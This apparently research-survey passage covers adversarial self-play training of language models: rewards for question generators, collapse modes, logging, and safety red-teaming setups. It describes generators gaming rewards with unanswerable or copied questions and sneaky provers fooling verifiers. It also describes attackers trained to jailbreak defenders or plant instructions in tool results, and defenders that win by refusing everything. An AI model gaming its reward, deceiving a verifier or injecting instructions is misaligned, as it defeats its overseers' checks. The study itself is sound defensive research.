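The solve-rate term made surprisingly little difference. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, and it worked almost as well. They suspect that a single number from eight attempts is too noisy to teach the generator what makes a bug hard. The expected reward is also fairly flat. In the table above, any p from 0.15 to 0.40 earns at least 88% of the maximum. But their runs lasted only 150 steps, which may be too few for the solve-rate term to help or hurt much.

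### Other formulas

The next table shows five rewards applied to three bad questions, with eight attempts per answerer. The chain has six links, and the answerer solves each link 80% of the time. Regret, explained below, also uses a stronger answerer that solves each link 90% of the time.

| Reward | Formula | Unanswerable | Hidden pick among four | Chain of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 − s | 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
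| Zero if all attempts fail | 1 − s if s > 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Medium difficulty | s(1 − s) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Regret | s of stronger − s of weaker | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Learning progress | accuracy after training − accuracy before | 0 or less | about 0 | 0 once practice stops helping |

The medium-difficulty reward looks small only because its maximum average is 0.22, at p = 0.5. It uses s(1 − s) because this is the variance of the answerer's marks, and the answerer learns nothing from a group of identical marks. The designer can choose a different target by using sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ, which peaks at s = a/(a + b). But the generator can match any target by making the answerer guess a hidden pick, such as a coin toss for s(1 − s). High variance makes the answerer's update large but doesn't guarantee that it will be useful.

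Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, use a bell-shaped version:

reward = exp[−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / w]

This reward is 1 at s = 0.5, and w sets the width of the bell. Unlike s(1 − s), it doesn't reach zero for an unanswerable question. With w = 0.1, such a question would still get a reward of 0.54, so w has to be small. As further protection, the generator writes from web documents that the answerer can't see, malformed questions get a negative reward, and the program skips a document if every valid question about it has a solve rate of 0 or 1. Average accuracy rose from 33.3% to 43.1% for a four-billion-parameter model. Two earlier self-play systems reached 40.6% and 41.8%, but they differed from this one in more than the reward.

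All these rewards require running the answerer on every candidate question, and on software tasks a single attempt can take tens of minutes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attempts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of a frozen model as it processes the task. The probe predicts whether the answerer would succeed in one, two or three of eight attempts. On coding puzzles, using this prediction as the reward raised the share of tasks in that range from 10.1% to 20.0% for one answerer and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a stronger one. With live attempts as the reward, the share for the weaker answerer reached 14.0%, and training took 53,700 attempts, compared with 22,600 to train the probe.

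The probe doesn't close the loophole, because it is trained on solve rates, and a question that asks for a hidden pick among four options would land in the target range 79% of the time. Training with the probe also concentrated the tasks on one topic, with about 74% on sorting and ordering, compared with 32% before training. Taking the lower score of two probes reduced this to 69%. The answerer was fixed in these experiments, so a designer who also trains the answerer would need to keep collecting new attempts as it improves.

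### Regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, faced the same problem with simulated mazes. One network placed the obstacles and another had to reach the goal. When the maze-builder's reward was the other network's failure, it had an incentive to wall off the goal completely. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second maze-runner, the antagonist, which shares the builder's reward. The original runner is the protagonist:

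regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

If neither runner can reach the goal, their scores are the same and the builder gets no reward, so it has to find mazes that one runner can solve and the other can't. As the protagonist masters simple mazes, the builder has to make harder ones. Agents trained this way did better on unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random or worst-case mazes.

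Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimising worst-case regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The result assumes that such a policy exists and that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, with smaller differences within each class than between them. Maximising the worst-case score doesn't guarantee this, because a single impossible maze can make the worst case equally bad for every policy. The theorem applies to the exact optimum, which training two networks may not reach.

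When the generator writes the questions, the designer can reward it with a stronger answerer's solve rate minus the weaker answerer's. This works like the accuracy drop, with the stronger answerer in place of the clean run. A question whose answer depends on an arbitrary choice the generator hides gets zero reward on average, because the stronger answerer can't guess that choice any better than the weaker one.

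However, PAIRED's method of estimating regret would bring the loophole back. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. That is reasonable in a maze, where one successful run proves that a path exists. But with eight guesses at a hidden pick, the antagonist's best score is 1 in 90% of cases, while the protagonist averages 0.25. The estimated regret therefore averages 0.65, the same as the hidden pick earned under the zero rule. More generally, if both answerers have the same chance p of being right on each guess, the expected estimate is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. A designer should therefore compare the answerers' average scores and let the reward go negative so that chance differences cancel.

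Regret doesn't stop tunnel vision either. In the chain example, the two answerers differ by 10 points on a single link but by 27 points on a chain of six, so chaining makes the reward larger without making the questions more varied. The generator also gets no reward for exposing a weakness that both answerers share, which is a serious drawback when the answerer is already among the best models available. The designer could make a stronger answerer by giving the same model more time, tools or the document the generator used to write the question. If the stronger answerer trains alongside the generator for a shared reward, as in PAIRED, the two could settle on a convention, such as always making "north" the hidden pick. The weaker answerer would then do worse until it learned the convention too.

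### Checks outside the reward

Another approach is to keep 1 − s as the reward and exclude bad questions from training. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Survive or Collapse* with a generator that writes a short Python program and an input for it, and an answerer that has to predict the output. A gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

Before training, the model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly on test programs. Training with the gate raised this to 71%. Without the gate, accuracy fell to 0.2%, even though every answer was still marked against a real execution. The generator had filled the training set with programs whose output depended on random hashing, the display of decimals or side effects, all hidden picks that arise naturally in Python. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy language in which every program gives one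 fixed integer. There, accuracy started at 53% and ended at 61% with the gate and 50% without it.

This is good evidence that the plain error reward can work if every question has a definite answer. But the gate tests only whether the program gives the same output each time it runs. A program that computes a cryptographic hash and prints the remainder after dividing it by four would pass, and an answerer that can't run code would have to guess. The pseudo-random test that Wei and colleagues describe uses the same trick.

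*Search Self-play* also uses a reward of 1 − s, for questions that need a web search. A question counts only if the answerer gets it right when given the generator's own search results. This check raised average accuracy from 49.5% to 58.5% on general questions and from 36.7% to 38.2% on questions that need several facts. The generator could still pass the check with "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which has a clear answer among five retrieved biographies but none on the open web. Adding four unrelated documents to the search results makes such questions less likely to pass, and raised the two averages to 60.0% and 41.6%. With seven unrelated documents, both averages were lower than with none. If the answer were a hidden choice among four options, the answerer could pass a single-attempt check by guessing a quarter of the time, so it would be safer to require several correct attempts.

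For tasks with no answer key, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) sets the generator's reward to 1 minus a judge model's average score for the answers. It adds a format check and a penalty for near-duplicate tasks, but neither detects a well-written task that nobody can do. The answerer trains only on the tasks with the most widely spread scores, which should keep most of the impossible ones out of its training, but the generator is still rewarded for them.

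### A guide that scores the question

Even a valid question of the right difficulty can be useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in long training runs on formal mathematics. The runs used 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so wrong answer keys aren't an issue. For each theorem that the answerer hasn't yet proved, the generator writes a related but simpler one. The answerer makes eight attempts at each.

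A third model, the guide, reads the unsolved theorem and the new one and scores the new one on a rubric:

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5. Complexity runs from 0 to 4 and describes the conclusion, and a value of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. The generator's reward is:

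reward = (1 − s) × guide score

The first factor becomes zero if every attempt fails or if s is among the top 30% in the batch. For example, a directly useful lemma (relevance 4) with a fairly simple conclusion (complexity 1) and no redundant premises gets a guide score of 6. If the answerer proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A problem made of unrelated clauses gets no reward, even if its difficulty is suitable.

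The guide's benefit is clearest in the theorems. Without the guide, the generator learned to write long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". The share of theorems with such conclusions rose from under 10% in the original set to nearly 100%, and the average conclusion became almost ten times as long. "Or" statements are probably a convenient way to adjust difficulty, because the answerer has to find a clause it can prove. The unguided generator produced more provable theorems for training than the guided one, but the answerer learned less from them.

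Bailey and colleagues measured the share of the 3,323 theorems that the answerer had proved at least once, and fitted a curve to estimate where it would level off. The estimate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, since the estimates vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data points are fitted, but the guided version was ahead throughout training. The full system levelled off 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. When the researchers removed the guide and also stopped showing the generator the unsolved theorems, it still wrote plenty of difficult problems, but the result was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, so difficulty alone evidently wasn't enough. Freezing the generator helped somewhat, but less than training it without a guide, because the answerer soon mastered all the frozen generator's problems.

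The answerer's learning algorithm also affected the generator. One common algorithm made the answerer almost deterministic, and most solve rates moved to 0 or 1. The generator earns no reward at either extreme, so it stopped learning.

The guide closes the loopholes that its rubric describes. Bailey and colleagues wrote the rubric after looking for flaws in the problems generated during a long test run, and they told the guide to mark those flaws down, so a new trick might need a new rule. The way the scores add up also lets an irrelevant lemma get 3 out of 8 if it is short and clean. The guide is never trained, and the researchers expect that it would have to learn before the method could handle the hardest problems.

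### Rewarding a question for what it teaches

The most direct way to value a question is to train the answerer on it and see if the answerer improves. A method called SOAR does this for groups of questions, training a copy of the answerer on each group and rewarding the group by the copy's gain in accuracy on a separate reference set. With this reward, unanswerable questions and hidden picks should get nothing, and a tunnel-vision generator should stop being rewarded when further practice no longer helps on the reference set.

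The drawback is the amount of compute required. *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR for comparison, and each step required 16 short training runs and 17 evaluations. This produced only two to four different reward values for 256 questions, since every question in a group shares one. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, more than 200 steps of *CompassPlay*'s own method took.

Their method estimates the benefit without doing the training. Let L be the answerer's loss on a set of reference problems, g_ref the gradient of that loss, and g the gradient of the loss on a correct solution to the new question. A small training step of size η on the new question would lower the reference loss by:

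L(θ) − L(θ − ηg) ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

Here θ denotes the answerer's weights. The dot product is positive when learning the new question also helps with the reference problems. But it also grows with the length of g, so the generator could raise it by writing questions with large gradients. If g_ref is (1, 0), a question with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3, while one with gradient (0.8, 0.6) has a dot product of only 0.8, even though its gradient points closer to the direction of g_ref. *CompassPlay* therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 0.6 for the first question and 0.8 for the second. In single runs, training with the cosine scored about 2 points higher than training with the dot product on coding and 3 points higher on mathematics.

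A hidden pick should have a cosine near zero, since learning to say "north" doesn't help solve a mathematics problem, though the paper doesn't test this. Someone training for robustness could use a reference set of questions that people wrote to mislead the model. The reward would then favour questions that help the answerer resist being misled.

In the main coding experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model both wrote and solved programming puzzles. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the generator never saw. The comparison reward was 1 − s, applied only to questions with both successes and failures.

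| Training | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Answerer only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Solve-rate reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The solve-rate reward added about 2 points on coding and nothing on mathematics compared with training only the answerer, although the figures for that baseline come from one run. The gradient reward did better on both, but its advantage on mathematics is uncertain. Its three runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the reference problems gave it information about mathematics that the other methods lacked. It also takes more compute per step. At an equal budget of 69 GPU-hours, its lead was 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

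The second experiment, which used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems, exposed a new loophole. The generator saw a theorem that the answerer had already proved, and the gradient of that proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match it was to copy the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many of them with only the names changed. The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by 1 minus the share of overlapping tokens, which kept copies below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards. Where possible, hiding the reference problems from the generator is a simpler protection. The coding experiment did this, so it needed no such factor.

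After 150 iterations, the system had proved 2,031 theorems with the novelty factor and 2,010 with the solve-rate reward. With the novelty factor, it reached 2,010 in only 93 iterations and used 40% fewer GPU-hours (2,787 against 4,652). These savings exaggerate the difference, because progress was so slow that a lead of 21 theorems amounted to many iterations of work. Each method was also run only once. Novelty alone can't explain the lead, since rewarding only novelty did worse than the solve-rate reward.

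## How training collapses and which measurements show it

Training can stop working even when every counted error is real and the reward favours the right material. There are five main ways for this to happen:

- The answerer almost never errs, so everything the generator writes gets the same reward and the generator learns nothing.
- The generator always wins, so every attacked run fails and the answerer learns nothing.
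- The generator repeats one trick, and the answerer learns to resist only that trick.
- Both models settle into moves that carry no information, such as giving every claim a 50% chance of being true.
- The answerer gets worse at clean questions.

Several of these outcomes look alike to a developer who watches only the rewards. An error reward near zero can mean that the answerer is robust, that the generator has stopped learning, or that the generator's only trick no longer works.

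### When the answerer almost never errs

Suppose the generator writes 16 hints for a question, the answerer tries once with each, and each try has a 1% chance of an error. The probability of no errors in 16 tries is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Every advantage is then zero, so the generator learns nothing from that question. About 14% of questions produce exactly one error, so nearly everything the generator learns comes from questions where only one hint misled the answerer.

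The shape of the reward also matters. Let e be the chance of an error on an attacked run, and let z be its log-odds (or logit), ln[e/(1 − e)]. Training moves z, so the useful comparison is how steeply each reward rises with z:

- if the reward is e, the slope is e(1 − e)
- if the reward is log e, the slope is 1 − e

At e = 0.01, the slope is 0.0099 without the logarithm and 0.99 with it, a hundredfold difference. At e = 0.5, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.5. The logarithm's slope approaches zero only when the generator already misleads the answering model almost every time.

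Generative adversarial networks have the same problem. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trained one network to produce samples and another, the discriminator, to tell them from real data. Let D be the probability the discriminator assigns to a generated sample being real. In the zero-sum version of the game, the generator minimises log(1 − D), known as the saturating loss. Its slope with respect to the log-odds of D has size D, so it almost vanishes when the discriminator confidently rejects the sample. With the non-saturating loss, the generator maximises log D instead, which gives a slope of 1 − D. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the only motivation for the change is to give each player a strong gradient when it is losing.

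Switching to the non-saturating loss doesn't make training stable by itself. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) calls this loss a heuristic and warns that its gradients can be unstable. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that, on a simple test problem, training with this loss doesn't converge to the solution when both networks update at once, even if they start near it.

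### Why the logarithm is hard to estimate

A discriminator outputs D as a number, so the program can take its logarithm directly. An answerer that replies in text gives only a right or wrong answer on each run. The share of wrong answers is an unbiased estimate of the error rate e, but the logarithm of that share is a biased estimate of log e, and it is minus infinity when every answer is right.

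*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies the same problem for models learning to solve tasks, writes the logarithm as a series. In the notation used here it is:

log e = −[(1 − e) + (1 − e)²/2 + (1 − e)³/3 + …]

The chance that k attacks in a row fail is (1 − e)ᵏ. When e is 0.01, this chance shrinks slowly as k grows, so hundreds of terms matter. Estimating the k-th term takes at least k attempts, so N attempts can recover roughly 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ of the gradient. That is 15% for 16 attempts, half for about 70 and 90% for about 230.

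To compute the advantage, the practical method subtracts the group's average reward as usual, but then divides by that average instead of by the standard deviation. It skips groups with no success. A single success in a group of 16 then gets an advantage of 15, compared with 3.87 under group relative policy optimisation. *ANCORA* (2026), a self-play system for verifiable reasoning, uses the same estimator.

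The next table compares the average slope for three kinds of update at e = 0.01. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the weights used in the first two rows.

| What the program does after subtracting the average | Slope with unlimited attempts | Slope with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.0099 | 0.0093 |
| Divides by the standard deviation | 0.099 | 0.037 |
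| Divides by the average, to approximate log e | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Under all three methods, the program learns nothing from the same 85% of questions. The logarithm only makes the program learn more from the other 15%, and it magnifies false errors just as much.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes how to get an unbiased gradient of the logarithm by sampling until a fixed number of attempts have succeeded. At a 1% error rate, this takes an average of 100 attempts per success. The paper also points out that no version of policy gradient can make progress if the model never succeeds.

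It is unclear whether a designer should use the logarithm. For a single question, any increasing function of e is maximized by the same solution. With many questions, the logarithm puts more of the training on those where the answerer is hardest to mislead. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer this to the plain success rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that the logarithm is the more principled objective, and its method beat the standard ones on every task it tested. But those tasks involved training models to solve problems, so the result may not carry over to a generator, whose opponent keeps changing.

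If the answerer is a verifier that outputs a probability, the program can take the logarithm of that number directly, which avoids most of the sampling problem.

### When the generator always wins

The answerer also stops learning when it almost never succeeds. If it succeeds on 1% of attacked runs, a group of eight runs contains no success 92% of the time, and the answerer learns nothing from such a group. The generator stops improving too, because all its material gets the same high reward. The answerer may be too weak, or the items may be broken so that no answerer could get them right. Adding clean runs gives the answerer something to learn from, but doesn't teach it to resist the attacks.

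Kirchner and colleagues tested how the relative size of the two models affects training. They varied the verifier's pretraining compute while keeping the prover the same, and used the SRC reward, which favours convincingness.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training; weak provers whose solutions are hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Stable training; much the same pattern at every size in the range |
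| Equal | Accurate provers whose solutions are hard to follow; the verifier doesn't become more robust in later rounds |

One solution from the run with the smallest verifier shows how bad the text became. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The solution contains repeated promises to introduce "useful notations", switches from ages to dollars, and ends with the statement that he paid $385.

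Kirchner and colleagues suggest a different explanation for each extreme. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions. A verifier that closely resembles the prover may be easier to fool, because the sneaky prover can simulate its mistakes. They caution that poor settings could also explain both failures, since they had tuned the verifier's training data only for a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute. A designer could test the second explanation with an equally large verifier from another model family, whose mistakes the prover should find harder to predict.

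These ratios come from one family of models on school mathematics and don't carry over to every kind of adversarial training. In *Seirênes*, the generator and answerer are the same model with different prompts. Yet Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter version for 699 main updates, about three times as long as their main runs, without a collapse. The hints kept lowering the success rate, and accuracy on two mathematics competitions kept improving. One possible reason is that the answerer solves problems whose correct answers are fixed, so it doesn't have to judge a solution that the generator controls.

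### When the generator repeats one trick

Repeating one trick is the best strategy against a fixed answerer. If trick A causes an error 60% of the time and trick B 50% of the time, the generator's average reward is highest when it always uses A. Once the answerer has learned to resist A, B becomes the better trick, but the generator may almost never try it. Zhang and colleagues collect 512 hints per step (two for each of 256 questions). If the probability of B has fallen to one in 10,000, B would appear about once every 20 steps.

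Safety training, where the generator writes requests meant to make another model misbehave, provides good evidence of this. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a generator 1,000 different starting requests to rewrite. When only the generator was trained, its attacks were varied at first but converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever the starting request. When the defending model was trained too, the attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by the distance between their language model embeddings.

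Training the defender too doesn't always keep attacks diverse. In early experiments for *GPT-Red*, attackers that trained alongside a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The generator in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests. Common remedies that make token choices more random did not make its attacks more diverse, and an adaptive version helped only slightly and was hard to tune. A generator can word the same trick in many ways, so high token randomness doesn't show that it has many strategies.

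It is better to label a sample of attacks by strategy and count the strategies in effective use:

effective number = exp(−sum of p_i × ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of attacks that use strategy i. Ten equally common strategies give a value of 10. If one strategy accounts for 91% of attacks and nine others for 1% each, the value is 1.6, although all ten are present.

A temporary drop in the generator's success is healthy. In one *GPT-Red* experiment, the attacker's success dropped each time the defender learned to stop a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. A drop is more worrying if success doesn't recover and the effective number of strategies is low.

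### When both models make empty moves

Anil and colleagues showed that a prover can do best by sending uninformative messages if it has to commit to a strategy before the verifier does. Something similar can happen even when the theory favours informative play. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train two language models in a protocol called prover–estimator debate and found that neither learned much (*When Debate Fails*, AAAI Summer Symposium Series).

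In this protocol, the prover (the generator) splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator (the answerer) gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one to split further, which is supposed to be the one the estimator has misjudged most. They repeat this until a claim is simple enough for an oracle, a trusted judge, to check. Under the theory's assumptions, an honest prover earns a positive reward on average, and a dishonest prover facing an estimator with accurate probabilities earns a negative one. The protocol is meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a claim that is too hard to check.

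Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, and then trained separately. The oracle was a pair of stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, which checked the last claim several times and took a majority vote.

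The estimator's reward for a claim was:

reward = −(y − p)²

Here p is the estimator's probability, and y is 1 if the oracle finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. The squared error is the Brier score, which a player minimises on average by reporting its true probability estimate. The estimator trained directly on this score after every batch of debates. The prover trained after every fifth batch, using group relative policy optimisation with a KL penalty. Its reward favoured claims that the estimator had misjudged and splits that led to a correct final answer. Guan and Hou describe this reward in words but give no formula, so it is hard to check how closely it matches the theory.

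| Measurement | Expected if training works | Result with the one-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's Brier score | Falls steadily | Fewer extreme values early on, then no clear improvement |
| Estimator's accuracy | Rises | Stays around 0.6 |
| Prover's average reward | Rises | Mostly negative, with brief positive spikes |
| Prover's KL divergence from its starting model | Grows as it learns | Almost flat |

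With models of three and eight billion parameters, Brier scores still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a published debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they came from, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

An estimate of 0.5 gives the estimator a loss of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. If half the claims are true and the estimator can't tell which, it can't do better on average. The prover then has little to learn from, because every claim is misjudged by the same amount and choosing claims carefully doesn't increase its reward. If the prover also writes incoherent claims, the estimator has no way to improve.

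Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty at equilibrium don't necessarily lead the models to that equilibrium. This seems right, but their evidence doesn't establish their further claim that the failure is structural rather than an artefact of scale. The flat KL divergence suggests that the prover barely changed, so it probably never converged on a bad strategy. They acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The prover was updated once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations contains only 20 prover updates. The largest model trained for just 120 iterations, which took four days.

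The debates were also shallow, the oracle's verdicts were noisy, and nothing directly rewarded the prover for writing coherent claims. Guan and Hou describe two comparison systems, a model that answers directly and a more conventional debate, but report no accuracy for either. They accept that the results don't refute the protocol. In Kenton and colleagues' work, models did learn usefully from a simpler form of debate with a frozen judge. Guan and Hou's experiment is therefore a reason not to rely on a reward just because it matches a theorem, but it provides little evidence about how stronger models would do with the same protocol.

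### When the answerer gets worse at clean questions

The answerer can learn to resist attacks in ways that make it less useful. It might refuse anything suspicious or lose skills that the training doesn't exercise. Liu and colleagues included harmless requests that look harmful in their safety game, because a defender that saw only harmful requests could win by refusing everything. This limited unnecessary refusals, but training only on the game's reward could still make the model worse at ordinary conversation.

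Sharing weights between the two roles may add to the problem. In Kirchner and colleagues' system, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. They suspect this was because it shared weights with the sneaky prover.

The accuracy drop can hide this collapse. If the answerer's success rate falls from 90% to 75% on clean runs and from 80% to 73% on attacked runs, the accuracy drop shrinks from 10 points to 2. The answerer then looks more robust even though it has become worse on both. The two success rates should therefore be logged separately, on a fixed set of questions that neither model trains on.

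### What to log

The share of groups with zero advantage is the most direct sign that a model has stopped learning, but only if the program counts these groups before discarding them. Zhang and colleagues remove them and wait until they have enough other groups for an update. A log of the updates alone would look normal even as the program needed more and more groups to fill each batch. They also retire questions that the answerer has mastered, which lowers the share of zero-advantage groups among the remaining questions. The log should include the retired questions and keep separate counts for the generator and the answerer.

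Two measurements called KL divergence are easy to confuse. One compares the model just before and just after an update, and should be small. In Zhang and colleagues' long run it never exceeded 0.003. The other compares the model with its starting point, and should grow if the model is learning. For Guan and Hou's prover, this second measurement stayed flat, which was a warning sign, although the same curve would have been reassuring for the first measurement.

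Invalid outputs should be counted separately. In Guan and Hou's runs without training, a few debates had a perfect Brier score of zero only because the estimator hadn't given a valid probability and the program had nothing to score.

Saved attacks and saved copies of the models can be used to test whether progress lasts. *GPT-Red* tested attackers from different points in training against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against almost all of them, which suggests that they had become more skilled in general rather than just adapting to the latest defender. If old attacks start working again on a new answerer, it has lost its resistance to them, and the two models may be cycling through the same strategies.

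The hardest case to judge is an answerer that has stopped making errors, because a stuck generator and a robust answerer produce nearly the same log. Sixteen runs without an error are weak evidence, since an answerer with a 17% error rate would still produce them one time in twenty. Ruling out a 1% error rate with the same confidence takes about 300 error-free runs. Even then, the result covers only the attacks that this generator writes, so the designer should also train new generators from scratch. Kirchner and colleagues did this with three different rewards. After the initial round, none of the new provers learned to reliably fool a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. A verifier with 1/1,000 of the compute remained vulnerable to provers trained with two of the three rewards until the fourth round.

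The table gives the usual pattern for each collapse, with honest convergence, in which the answerer really has become robust, in the first row.

| State | Clean success | Attacked success | Zero-advantage groups | Valid items | Diversity of attacks | Earlier attacks | Difference from honest convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest convergence | High and steady | Rises close to clean | Rise for both models | Steady | Stays broad | Keep failing | – |
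| Answerer almost never errs, generator stuck | High and steady | Close to clean | Rise for both models | Steady | Little change | Mostly fail | New generators or many more attempts find errors |
| Generator always wins | Steady or falling | Near zero | Rise for both models, with every attacked run wrong | Often fall | Varies | Keep working | Attacked success is low |
| Generator repeats one trick | Steady | Rises once the answerer resists the trick | Rise as the trick stops working | Steady | Falls | Other old tricks may work again | Attacks of a different kind succeed |
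| Both make empty moves | Flat | Flat | Can stay low, because noise makes rewards differ | May fall | Varies | Work about as well as new ones | Neither model does better than its untrained version |
| Answerer gets worse at clean questions | Falls | Steady or rising | Varies | Steady | Varies | Often fail | The accuracy drop shrinks because clean success falls |

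## Schedules, opponents and regularisation that keep training stable

Each of these collapses has at least one proposed remedy, but researchers usually introduce several together, so it is often unclear which one helped. The best evidence comes from removing one part of a system and retraining it with everything else unchanged. The table lists the main choices roughly in the order a builder faces them.

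| Choice | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start for the generator | Answerer almost never errs | Collecting successful examples | Yes, three runs; worse without it, but close to the noise |
| Longer turns for each model | Models circle | Slower response to the opponent | Yes, three runs; little difference |
| Restarting both models each round | Damage builds up | Relearning every round | No |
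| Averaged model weights | Models circle | One extra copy of each model | Yes; much worse without them |
| Several different opponents | Generator repeats one trick | Running every opponent | Early runs only, no figures |
| Saved past opponents | Answerer forgets old tricks | Fewer runs against the latest opponent | Yes, one run; slightly worse without them |
| Separate weights for the two roles | Answerer gets worse at clean questions | Twice the memory | No |
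| Separate update streams and age limits | One kind of data swamps the rest | More bookkeeping | No |
| Retiring mastered questions | Wasted computation | Later forgetting goes unseen | No |
| KL penalty | Models drift or circle | Holds models near their old habits | No |
| Training only on successes | Unstable updates | Failures teach nothing | Compared with other methods |
| Pairwise judgements | Models exploit the judge's scores | Two samples per comparison | Yes; much worse without them |
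| Non-zero-sum rewards | Generator wins with gibberish | More rules to design | No |
| Normalising each reward separately | One reward drowns out another | Magnifies noise | Yes, three runs; worse without it, but close to the noise |

Many of these experiments come from safety training, where an attacker takes the generator's place and tries to make a defender misbehave. The training loop is much the same, but a judge model often decides which model won, because there is no answer key.

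### Starting with a generator that sometimes succeeds

When each hint has a 1% chance of misleading the answerer, 85% of groups of 16 hints contain no successful hint, so the generator learns nothing from them. If the chance were 10%, only 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of groups would have this problem. A warm start raises the chance before reinforcement learning begins, usually by training the generator on examples that misled the answerer.

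The builder can collect these examples from the generator itself. At a 1% success rate, 1,000 examples take about 100,000 attempts, roughly what *Seirênes* uses in 16 training steps. But a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a hint works. If the answerer would have failed 0.5% of the runs anyway, half of the collected examples are failures that the hint didn't cause. Each apparent success is therefore worth rerunning several times before the builder keeps it.

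A stronger model can also supply the examples. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this with an attacker and a defender, where the defender is an agent that uses tools such as email on a user's behalf and the attacker plants instructions in what the tools return. Two stronger models attacked the untrained defender, and a program checked which attacks had worked. The attacker then trained on 3,995 successful conversations. Its success rate against the untrained defender rose from 38.8% to 49.6%, and later to 65.7% with reinforcement learning. The warm start evidently helped, but an attacker that already succeeds 38.8% of the time is in a very different position from a generator facing a robust answerer. The researchers also didn't train a full system without the warm start.

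*Learning to Attack and Defend* ran that test. Its method, AdvGRPO, warms up the attacker with reinforcement learning instead of examples. The attacker first trains alone against a frozen GPT-4.1, then together with a weaker defender. Without the warm start, the defender soon dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering new attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the trained defender on four test sets, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

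| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| No warm start | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |
| Turns of 1 step instead of 10 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |

All four averages are worse without the warm start, but the ten-point difference on WildJailbreak is about as large as its standard error, and the difference on HarmBench is about twice its standard error. These results suggest that the warm start helps, but three runs are too few to confirm it.

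A generator may refuse to write misleading text, but removing its refusals doesn't make it good at misleading. Against GPT-4.1, a 14-billion-parameter model without refusals succeeded on 22.5% of one set of requests, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary version. AdvGRPO training raised the ordinary version's success rate to 79.1%.

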